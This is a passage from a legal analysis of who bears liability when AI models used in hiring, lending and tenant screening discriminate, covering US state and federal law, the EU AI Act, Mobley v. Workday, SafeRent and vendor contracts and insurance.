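Campbell alleged that the model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Suppose two applicants have the same income and credit record, but 12% of borrowers from the first applicant's college default, compared with 4% from the second's. The model would score the first applicant lower because of other borrowers' defaults. Earnest had also automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, the US permanent residence permit. Campbell also alleged that Earnest had not tested its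 models for disparate impact and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons.

Under the settlement, Earnest had to write policies for its models, test them for unfair results and report to the attorney general. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The case still matters to other lenders because Campbell relied on consumer-protection and fair-lending law, without needing a statute about AI. Any state with a broad consumer-protection act could try the same approach, although the CFPB's rule has since weakened arguments that depend on the federal credit statute.

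### States that look at effects

Illinois has the most direct rule on hiring. House Bill 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act and took effect on 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI that "has the effect" of subjecting employees to discrimination in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and they must tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions.

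The employer's office in Chicago can therefore be liable for its CV screener even if nobody intended to reject women. Its defence is less clear, because the amendment does not set out a justification such as business necessity, and a court would have to decide whether to read one in. An applicant can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and then sue for legal fees and losses, including back pay.

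California reached a similar position through regulations in force since 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to "automated-decision systems", which include software that only helps a person decide. In the regulations' examples, a game that measures reaction time may screen out people with certain disabilities, and software that analyses facial expressions or tone of voice may disadvantage people because of disability, race or national origin. The employer may have to offer such applicants another way to show that they can do the job.

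Applicants in California can complain to the state's Civil Rights Department or sue, and state law, unlike Title VII, does not cap compensatory or punitive damages. The state's regulations give weight to anti-bias testing and require employers to keep records.

New Jersey's rules, which its Division on Civil Rights adopted in December 2025, apply to housing, lending, contracts and places open to the public as well as employment, and they expressly mention automated tools. A company whose practice has a disparate impact must show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.

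For the Newark office, New Jersey's rules look much like Title VII did before the Justice Department proposed to narrow it. For a lender, they restore a claim that federal agencies have abandoned. Civil penalties rise from $10,000 for a first violation to $50,000 for repeated ones, and claimants can also sue for damages.

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 has barred employers from defending themselves by pointing out that an automated system made the decision. Few courts would have accepted that defence anyway. More detailed duties to inform applicants and employees about automated employment tools start on 1 October 2027, and vendors will have to give employers enough information to comply. A person with a discrimination claim must still take it first to the state's Commission on Human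 Rights and Opportunities.

Cities can add their own requirements, as New York City has done with compulsory bias audits of hiring tools.

### Texas and the intent standard

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation after receiving notice. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the company could have corrected but did not, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that cannot be corrected.

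The CV screener would probably pass this test. The employer in Austin did not choose it to exclude women, and a gap of nine percentage points would not prove otherwise. Internal messages showing a wish to exclude mothers would change this assessment.

An accountant rejected for a job in Austin can still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII or Texas's older employment statute, which has its own provisions on disparate impact. The 2026 act limits what the attorney general can do under that act, but it does not remove these claims.

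### Colorado's replacement act

Colorado passed the first broad US statute on algorithmic discrimination, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024. It would have required vendors and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. The legislature postponed its effective date to 30 June 2026, then replaced the act in May 2026.

The Colorado General Assembly's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, is mainly about informing people and contains no duty of reasonable care. It does not require deployers to run risk-management programmes or carry out impact assessments, although Mills writes that they must still do both. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists both among the elements that the legislature dropped.

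The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, employment, homes, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers a system whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants. Software that only organises CVs for a recruiter to read falls outside the act. The CV screener falls inside, and the Denver office would have to take these steps:

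1. Before using the screener, it must give applicants a clear notice that it uses automated technology in the decision. A prominent notice near the online application form is enough.
2. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe in plain language the decision and the part the screener played in it. It must also explain how to ask for more information, including the name of the system, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used.
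3. If the applicant asks, it must explain how to correct inaccurate data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. That person must have authority to override the result, must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply default to the software's output.

The vendor must tell the employer what the system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and its known limitations. Both companies must keep records for at least three years. Some sectors have exceptions, including accommodations for insurers, creditors and health-care organisations that already follow other rules (Holland & Knight, 2026).

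Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation, but that provision expires in 2030 and need not apply to knowing or repeated violations. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Under Colorado's consumer-protection law, each affected consumer can count as a separate violation, so an employer that failed to send explanations to 500 rejected applicants could in theory owe $10 million.

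The act creates no new private right to sue, but it leaves claims under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act in place, and an employer cannot defend against them by showing that it complied with the notice duties. The act also requires courts to divide fault between vendors and deployers in such cases. The notices may make claims more likely, because rejected applicants will now learn that software played a part.

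### xAI's suit and the federal attempts at preemption

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company that makes the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the 2024 act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* sets out four theories:

- The act violated freedom of speech by compelling speech and favouring some viewpoints.
- It regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened trade between states.
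- Its key terms were too vague.
- It denied equal protection of the law.

xAI's most distinctive claim concerns speech. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company argued that the act would make developers abandon the objective pursuit of truth and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The xAI (2026) complaint also cited Colorado's own doubts about the act. Weiser, the defendant, had joined the governor and others in May 2025 in asking the legislature to delay it.

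The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports the department's argument that the act both compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex and religion. The reasoning resembles the department's attack on disparate impact. This argument was stronger because the 2024 act's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted the use of a system to widen an applicant pool for diversity.

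The case paused before the court ruled on any of these points. Colorado could have argued that the act regulated systems used for decisions such as those about jobs and loans, so Grok could have kept answering political questions as xAI wished. On trade between states, the Supreme Court held in a 2023 case about pork that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects businesses elsewhere. Colorado could also have argued that reasonable care never required quotas, because a company could meet that standard by testing a model and removing inputs irrelevant to the job. This is a stronger reply to the claim that the act compelled discrimination than to the claim that it authorised some.

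On 27 April the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines in the case. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the 2024 act or its replacement. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) explains that the order also in effect stopped the attorney general from enforcing the law in the meantime.

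Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August and took comments until at least 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The final rules are due before 1 January 2027. If the office adopted them on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January to file its motion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that the suit could delay the new act.

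The replacement removes much of what xAI objected to. A company can hardly argue that a duty to explain a rejected job application forces it to change the political views its model expresses. xAI could still object to compelled disclosures, but courts often allow governments to require factual information about a product or service. Employers in Colorado would be unwise to assume that the suit will relieve them of the new duties.

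The case is part of a wider federal effort to displace state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and the White House published a framework for national legislation in March 2026. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that another federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had already repealed it.

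An executive order cannot cancel a state statute on its own. The administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and Mills noted in October 2026 that there was still no federal AI law. State civil rights statutes that apply equally to software and human managers are harder to attack as AI regulation than an act like Colorado's. Illinois, California and New Jersey put their rules in such statutes, so those rules will probably last longer.

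### The European Union

In Madrid the employer must comply with discrimination law and, later, with the EU's AI Act. Discrimination law lets a rejected applicant bring a claim, while the AI Act imposes duties on companies before anyone has complained. The AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU, so the employer would not avoid it by running the model from Austin.

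The characteristics that EU discrimination law protects vary by sector. It covers race in employment, housing, goods and services, and it covers sex in employment and most goods and services. Its rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation apply only to employment and training. A bank whose model penalises older borrowers therefore has to check national law, which is often broader.

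Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort people by biometric data to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions, and systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The main duties on bias concern "high-risk" systems. These include software that filters job applications, evaluates employees, scores creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance. A private landlord's tenant-screening model is not on the list, though discrimination law still covers the landlord. The vendor of a high-risk system must do the following:

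- examine the training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures to prevent and reduce them
- use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system
- guard against feedback loops, in which a system that goes on learning treats its own biased outputs as new evidence
- design the system so that a person can oversee it and is aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily

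The deployer must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and inform workers before using it on them. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative. Public bodies, lenders that score credit, and companies that price life or health insurance must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

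These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The employer in Madrid therefore has another 16 months to meet the AI Act's standards for its screener, but the delay does not protect it from discrimination claims in the meantime.

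People harmed by a system can complain to a national authority under the AI Act, but the act gives them no right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025. This leaves the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the directive, even a manufacturer that was not careless must pay for harm caused by its defective product. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. According to its preamble, purely economic loss and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own.

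The rejected accountant therefore cannot use the directive to recover a lost salary. She might have a claim if the rejection caused a diagnosed psychological illness, but proving that the software was defective and caused the illness would be difficult. The directive is much more useful to a patient if a diagnostic system missed their skin cancer because its developer had trained it mostly on images of light skin. That patient has suffered a physical injury, and the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence about the system. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

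### The rules side by side

The table shows the rules as of December 2026. Where a row mentions private claims, the person affected can go to court, sometimes after first complaining to an agency.

| Place and law | Decisions covered | Main rule on stereotyped decisions | Who can act | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Title VII | Employment | No disparate treatment or unjustified disparate impact | Private claimants; the EEOC for disparate treatment | Back pay and court orders; capped damages for intentional discrimination |
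| US, Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lending | No disparate treatment; the CFPB's rule rejects disparate impact | Private claimants and federal agencies | Damages and court orders |
| US, Fair Housing Act | Housing and mortgages | No disparate treatment or unjustified disparate impact | Private claimants; federal agencies are retreating from disparate impact | Damages and court orders |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Employment | No AI with a discriminatory effect; notice required | State agency and private claimants | Damages, back pay and legal fees |
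| California, 2025 regulations | Employment | No discriminatory automated system, whether by treatment or impact | State agency and private claimants | Uncapped damages |
| New Jersey, 2025 rules | Employment, housing, lending, contracts and public places | No unjustified disparate impact | State agency and private claimants | Damages; penalties of $10,000 to $50,000 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Employment | Automation is no defence; more notice duties from October 2027 | State commission and private claimants for discrimination | Remedies under existing discrimination law |
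| Texas, 2026 act | Any use of AI | No intentional discrimination | Attorney general only | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Seven sectors, from January 2027 | Notice, explanation and human review | Attorney general only; private discrimination claims continue under older law | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| EU, discrimination law | Employment; for race and sex, also most goods and services | No direct or unjustified indirect discrimination | Private claimants and, in many countries, equality bodies | Remedies set by national law |
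| EU, AI Act | High-risk uses, from December 2027 | Vendors must check data for bias; deployers must oversee and monitor | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, Product Liability Directive | Defective products, including software | Compensation for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for discrimination alone | Injured individuals | Damages without proof of fault |

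## Whether the vendor or the deployer pays

US civil rights law focuses on whoever makes the decision, so a deployer cannot defend itself by pointing out that another company built the software. HR Brew's *Workday's AI lawsuit keeps spotlight on AI-powered recruiting* notes that federal agencies have taken the same view of tools from outside vendors. Rejected applicants also usually know the employer's name but seldom the vendor's.

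The employer with the CV screener must justify penalizing employment gaps, but only the vendor knows how heavily the model weighs them and why. If the vendor won't explain, the employer may lose a case it could have won.

The employer also has no automatic right to pass the cost on to the vendor. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that Northwest Airlines, which owed back pay to female cabin crew under Title VII and the Equal Pay Act, could not use either statute to demand a contribution from the unions that had negotiated the wages. An employer that wants a vendor to share the cost of a Title VII claim therefore normally needs a contract that requires it. Meanwhile, applicants have begun to sue vendors directly, since one suit can then challenge a tool that thousands of employers use.

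### The claims against Workday and the "agent" ruling

The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time.

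*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes some of his rejections. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he said, matched those of the contract job he already had there. He alleged that Workday's tools learned from biased data and reproduced employers' prejudices, and that the personality tests some employers required would screen out people with depression. He claimed intentional discrimination based on race and age, and disparate impact based on race, age and disability.

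Workday replied that the employment statutes did not apply to a software vendor. In January 2024 the court dismissed the first complaint because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency", one of the categories the statutes cover. According to the law firm Proskauer, he amended the complaint a month later to argue that Workday was an "indirect employer" or an "agent" of its customers.

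Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory on 12 July 2024. The federal statutes on race and sex, age, and disability all define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Other federal courts had held agents liable when an employer delegated one of its traditional functions to them, and Lin counted rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview among those functions. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software performed them, partly because the rejections in the middle of the night suggested that no person was involved.

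Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from people. In an earlier case, an outside administrator had calculated pensions using mortality tables that resulted in smaller pensions for women. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

She also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool rejects every graduate of a historically Black college, but its customers don't. Workday's lawyer conceded that the customers could not be liable for intentional discrimination without that knowledge. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent either, nobody would be liable.

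The hypothetical is a good argument for the agent theory in general, but a weaker one for Mobley's own case. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims continue. Employers can be liable for disparate impact whether or not they knew how the tool worked, so applicants could still sue the employers.

Under the ruling, a vendor is not an employer's agent if its tool merely applies criteria the employer has chosen. Lin compared such a tool to a spreadsheet that an employer sorts by age to ignore everyone above a cut-off. A vendor is therefore more exposed to liability the more its tool itself contributes to the decision. At this stage, Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. The law firm Seyfarth doubts that most employers would say they had delegated rejections to Workday.

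### The age collective

On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people join by opting in. The plaintiffs had to show that the collective's members were "similarly situated". Courts in the region test this twice, leniently before most of the evidence has been gathered and more strictly afterwards. Passing the first test only lets the plaintiffs notify potential members.

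The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". That phrase applies if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and the result was anything other than a recommendation to hire. Workday must also have passed the result to the employer, or its software must have rejected the applicant automatically.

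Workday objected that the collective had no members because the company makes no recommendations. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advertisement and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant rated "low" could count as someone denied a recommendation. The parties still had to agree on which ratings counted as a denial.

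Workday also argued that customers could switch off its AI features and that the effects would differ between employers. Lin answered that the definition already excluded applicants to employers that did not use those features. For the remaining applicants, Lin said, the plaintiffs could try to use statistics to prove an overall effect on older applicants, even if some employers showed none.

Some members were unqualified for some of the jobs, but that did not matter either, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. That injury is enough to ask a court to order changes to the software, but Lin suggested deciding damages individually at a later stage.

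Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and warned that there could be hundreds of millions of claimants. Lin did not think the breadth of the alleged discrimination justified leaving the people affected uninformed.

The case then moved slowly, and the parties did not settle the plan for notifying applicants until December 2025. In her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". They had received a list of Workday's customers in October and had not subpoenaed any of them. A press release from the lawyers' firm, Wiggins Childs, *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), announced a deadline of 7 March 2026 for applicants to join, and more than 15,000 did.

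### The rulings of March, June and July 2026

On 6 March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. HR Dive (2026) reports that Workday had relied on Congress's failure to pass amendments covering applicants, and on contrary decisions by the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits. Those decisions still bind trial courts in states such as Illinois and Georgia, so whether applicants can bring such a claim may depend on where they sue. These claims are also easier to defend against than claims about race or sex, because a defendant can win by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, a lower standard than business necessity.

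The same order dismissed the claims under California law because the plaintiffs had not tied them to the state. It also dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff who had survived cancer and had asthma, because the complaint did not explain how the software would disadvantage someone with those conditions. Lin allowed the plaintiffs to try again on both. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing doubted that screening tools could detect cancer or asthma, but expected many more claims about what AI can infer from an application.

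On 22 June, Lin accepted that applicants living outside California can use California law against Workday, because the plaintiffs alleged in their amended complaint that Workday designs and controls its tools at its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that she relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, under which a business acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, whether or not the employer is liable.

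This ruling could cost vendors more than the federal rulings, because many software companies have their headquarters in California, which does not cap damages for employment discrimination.

The disability claim also survived. The plaintiffs now alleged that the tools could detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern consistent with treatment and recovery. A career gap like those the CV screener penalises could be one such sign. Lin decided only that her earlier order allowed the plaintiffs to add this theory, and did not consider whether the software actually detects these signs. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes a statement in which Workday said that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else".

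Workday asked for permission to appeal the age ruling immediately. Lin refused on the ground that an appeal in the middle of the case would not advance it, according to the case summary in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Vendors will therefore probably wait a long time for an appeals court to decide whether applicants can bring these claims.

### Workday's attempt to break up the case

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes as well. BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers.

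Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes certifying the classes, and the other asks Lin to decertify the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. Few would, because proving a case against a large software company costs far more than most applicants could recover. Lin will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

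Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective action. It says the case involves three features, which two companies built using different data and which each customer configures for itself. It also argues that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

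The last point is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who must eventually prove that the tools caused a disparity. Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The company says the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But the 2024 figures imply only about eight offers for every 100 applications, so rejection or silence is the likely outcome at either group of employers. Comparing the scores or interview rates of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications would be more useful.

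No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone. If Workday wins in March, the agent theory will survive, but vendors will have much less to fear from it, because applicants will find it hard to combine their claims across hundreds of employers.

### Tenant scores

SafeRent, a vendor that scores rental applicants for landlords, has already paid after being sued over its scores. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have covered much of her rent. SafeRent gave her a score of 324, but the building's managers wanted at least 443. She and another voucher holder sued in 2022, alleging that the score gave great weight to credit history and ignored vouchers, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

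Suppose the rent is $1,800 a month and the voucher pays $1,300. An applicant with old credit card debts might well struggle to pay $1,800 but have no trouble paying the remaining $500. A score that leaves out the voucher overstates the landlord's risk.

In *Louis v. SafeRent*, SafeRent argued that landlords, not SafeRent, made the housing decisions. But the Fair Housing Act forbids making housing unavailable because of race and does not limit that ban to landlords, so in July 2023 the court let the main claims continue. SafeRent settled for $2.275 million, including legal fees, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless independent experts had validated the score. That restriction may matter more to other vendors than the money because it affects the product's design.

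In the same month, a trial judge in Connecticut ruled the other way in a case against the same business, under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, over software that flagged applicants' criminal records. The judge found that the vendor was not liable under the Fair Housing Act because the landlord had chosen which records should count and had made the decision itself. The ruling resembles Lin's comparison with a spreadsheet and suggests that a vendor is safer selling a filter that customers set themselves than a score the vendor designed.

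### Scores as consumer reports and as decisions

Job applicants filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in California in January 2026 against a company that sells software for ranking candidates. According to HR Dive, they allege that Eightfold gathered personal information from unverified outside sources and used it, without applicants' knowledge or consent, to rank them by "likelihood of success". Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, describes the legal basis as consumer-reporting law, and the suit does not raise the question of discrimination.

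The main federal statute in that field, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers credit bureaus and other companies that assemble or evaluate information about people so that others can make decisions about them, including hiring decisions. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining a report from one of these companies, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The company that produced the report must let people see their file and dispute errors.

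The applicants do not need to show that Eightfold's rankings disadvantage any group, so they do not need the demographic data that the *Mobley* plaintiffs lack. The statute also provides damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, without proof of loss. For 50,000 applicants, that would be $5 million to $50 million. Eightfold's liability may depend on where its software gets its information, because a vendor that adds information from other websites looks much more like a reporting agency than one that only analyses the CV an applicant sent to the employer.

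In Europe, data protection law can treat a score itself as a decision. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman whose bank had refused her credit asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described the method in general terms, withheld the weights as trade secrets and said the bank had made the decision.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was worried about a gap much like the one in Lin's hypothetical. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would otherwise have owed no explanation because it would not have counted as making a decision.

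The General Data Protection Regulation allows fully automated decisions with serious effects only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must normally be able to contest the decision and have a human review it. The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning probably extends to a CV score that recruiters in Madrid almost always follow. The reasoning doesn't make the vendor liable for discrimination, but people can claim compensation for breaches of the regulation. A rejected applicant can also demand an explanation, which might support a discrimination claim against the employer.

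### What a contract can shift

After SCHUFA, a vendor can become a decision-maker just because its customers follow its scores too closely, and deployers can be liable for a model they have never been able to inspect. Each side therefore tries to control the other through their contract. Ashlee Difuntorum, a lawyer interviewed by HR Brew, advises employers to ask vendors how they prevent discriminatory effects and to write the answers into the contract.

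If a vendor gives a warranty about its system, the deployer can claim its losses if the warranty turns out to be false. A warranty that software is "free of bias" is hard to enforce because nobody has defined what would count as a breach. A better warranty commits the vendor to having compared the pass rates of men and women for each release, to handing over the results and to reporting any later problem within a fixed time.

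Audit rights let the deployer run its own tests on the system. The employer with the CV screener would want permission to run test CVs through it, including pairs that differ only in a career gap, and to give the results to its own expert. Some vendors' standard terms forbid customers from running such tests or publishing the results.

The deployer also needs access to data. In *Mobley*, Workday stores the applicants' data, but its customers' contracts bar it from looking at confidential personal information except under a court order. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that this exception did not give Workday "control" of the data, so it did not have to produce the data for the plaintiffs. The same order protected Workday's bias tests as privileged. According to Maatman and colleagues, some subpoenaed customers were telling the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. An employer defending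 itself could have similar trouble getting data unless its contract specifies who keeps the scores and the version of the model that produced them, for how long, and how quickly the vendor must supply them.

An indemnity goes further than a warranty. One party promises to cover the other's losses from claims by outsiders, usually including legal fees. The party that pays usually also controls the defence, but a vendor defending a deployer has a reason to argue that the deployer configured the tool badly. The deployer should therefore insist on its own lawyer and a veto over settlements that blame it.

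Courts do not always enforce indemnities for discrimination. In 2010 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit refused to let the owner of flats that were inaccessible to disabled people recover its losses from the architect. It reasoned that owners would be less careful to obey the law if they could shift the whole cost to someone else. But in 2017 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed Los Angeles to pursue a contractor over inaccessible bus facilities. Contracts that make each party pay for its own failings are the safest choice in either region.

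From January 2027, Colorado courts must divide fault between vendors and deployers in discrimination cases. Dupree (2026) explains in *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* that a contract will not be able to shift liability for one party's own discriminatory acts or omissions to the other. A vendor will not be liable if the deployer used the system for something other than its intended purpose. This gives vendors a reason to define that purpose narrowly, so deployers should read the definition before they sign.

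### One settlement under two contracts

Suppose the rejected women sue both the vendor of the CV screener and the employer, which pays the vendor $200,000 a year for the software. The two companies settle for $2 million. The vendor had noticed the effect of the gap penalty in its own tests and told nobody. The employer had set the pass mark without checking whom it would exclude. An arbitrator puts 60% of the fault on the vendor and 40% on the employer.

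| | Vendor's standard contract | Negotiated contract |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's promises | None about hiring results | Tests every release and discloses the results |
| Claims by applicants | Employer indemnifies the vendor for everything | Each indemnifies the other for its own share of the fault |
| Cap on what the vendor owes the employer | One year's fees: $200,000 | Five years' fees: $1 million |
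| Employer pays | $2 million | $1 million |
| Vendor pays | Nothing | $1 million |

Under the standard contract, the employer pays the full amount however fault is divided, because it has promised to cover the vendor's share too. Under the negotiated contract, the vendor's share is $1.2 million, but the cap limits its payment to $1 million and the employer must pay the remaining $200,000. Employers should therefore negotiate the cap as hard as the indemnity. They should also ask whether the vendor could pay, since a start-up with $300,000 in the bank and no insurance cannot honour a $1 million promise.

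If the claims arose under Colorado's discrimination law after the new act takes effect, the employer's promise to cover the vendor's $1.2 million would be void. It is less clear whether the cap would also be void, because limiting what the vendor owes the employer may not count as indemnifying the vendor. Either way, the cap binds only the two companies that agreed to it, so it would not limit what applicants could recover by suing the vendor directly.

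### What insurance covers

Employers usually insure against these claims with employment practices liability insurance. It covers discrimination claims by employees and, under most policies, by job applicants, and it pays for lawyers as well as settlements and damages. Legal fees normally count towards the policy's limit, so a long case leaves less for a settlement or damages. *Mobley* has lasted almost four years without reaching whether the software discriminates. Policies seldom pay fines or the cost of changing a hiring system to comply with a court order.

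Whether insurance covers a discrimination claim can depend on whether the discrimination was intentional. New York's insurance regulator has long allowed insurers to cover disparate impact but not a company's own intentional discrimination, and California bars insurance for wilful wrongdoing. An employer that keeps using a screening tool because it excludes mothers might therefore have to pay the damages itself.

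Vendors more often rely on technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' losses when a product fails. It is less suited to discrimination claims, which some policies exclude. A vendor's employment practices policy may cover claims only from its own staff and applicants, not from people its customers reject. A vendor in Workday's position could therefore lack clear coverage under either policy.

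Both kinds of policy also commonly exclude liability that a company took on by contract and would not otherwise have had. Under the standard contract in the example, the employer's $2 million includes the vendor's $1.2 million share. If the employer's policy covers losses above the first $250,000 and the insurer successfully invokes this exclusion, the insurer pays $550,000 of the employer's own $800,000 share, and the employer pays the remaining $1.45 million. The employer could reply that the applicants might have recovered the full $2 million from it even without the contract, but it would be arguing this with its insurer after the settlement.

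Insurers have started to explicitly exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. These policies cover bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, but usually not employment claims. The new exclusions therefore matter more to a company whose chatbot insults or defames people than to a company that uses AI to score CVs.

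The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion, which removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI. It is meant for errors and omissions policies and for directors and officers policies. A vendor of screening software that accepted it would have almost no errors and omissions cover left for its main product. Insurers can add such exclusions at renewal, and these policies generally cover claims made during the policy year, so a company can lose its protection for a model it deployed years earlier.

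## When engineers and managers are personally exposed

A rejected applicant in the United States can rarely sue the engineer who built a hiring model or the manager who approved it. Federal employment statutes make the employer liable, and malpractice law does not cover software engineers. The main exceptions are people who use a model to exclude applicants of a particular race, knowingly help an employer break state law, or lie about what the model does. British law goes further and can hold employees liable for discrimination at work even if they did not know it was unlawful.

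There seems to be no public judgment holding an engineer personally liable for a biased model. In *Mobley*, the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* names Workday as the only defendant, and the iTutorGroup, Earnest and SafeRent settlements were also with companies. Claimants have little to gain by adding an engineer, since the company has more money and is liable for what its staff do at work. But courts have held individuals liable for ordinary discrimination under some of the laws below, so engineers are not necessarily immune.

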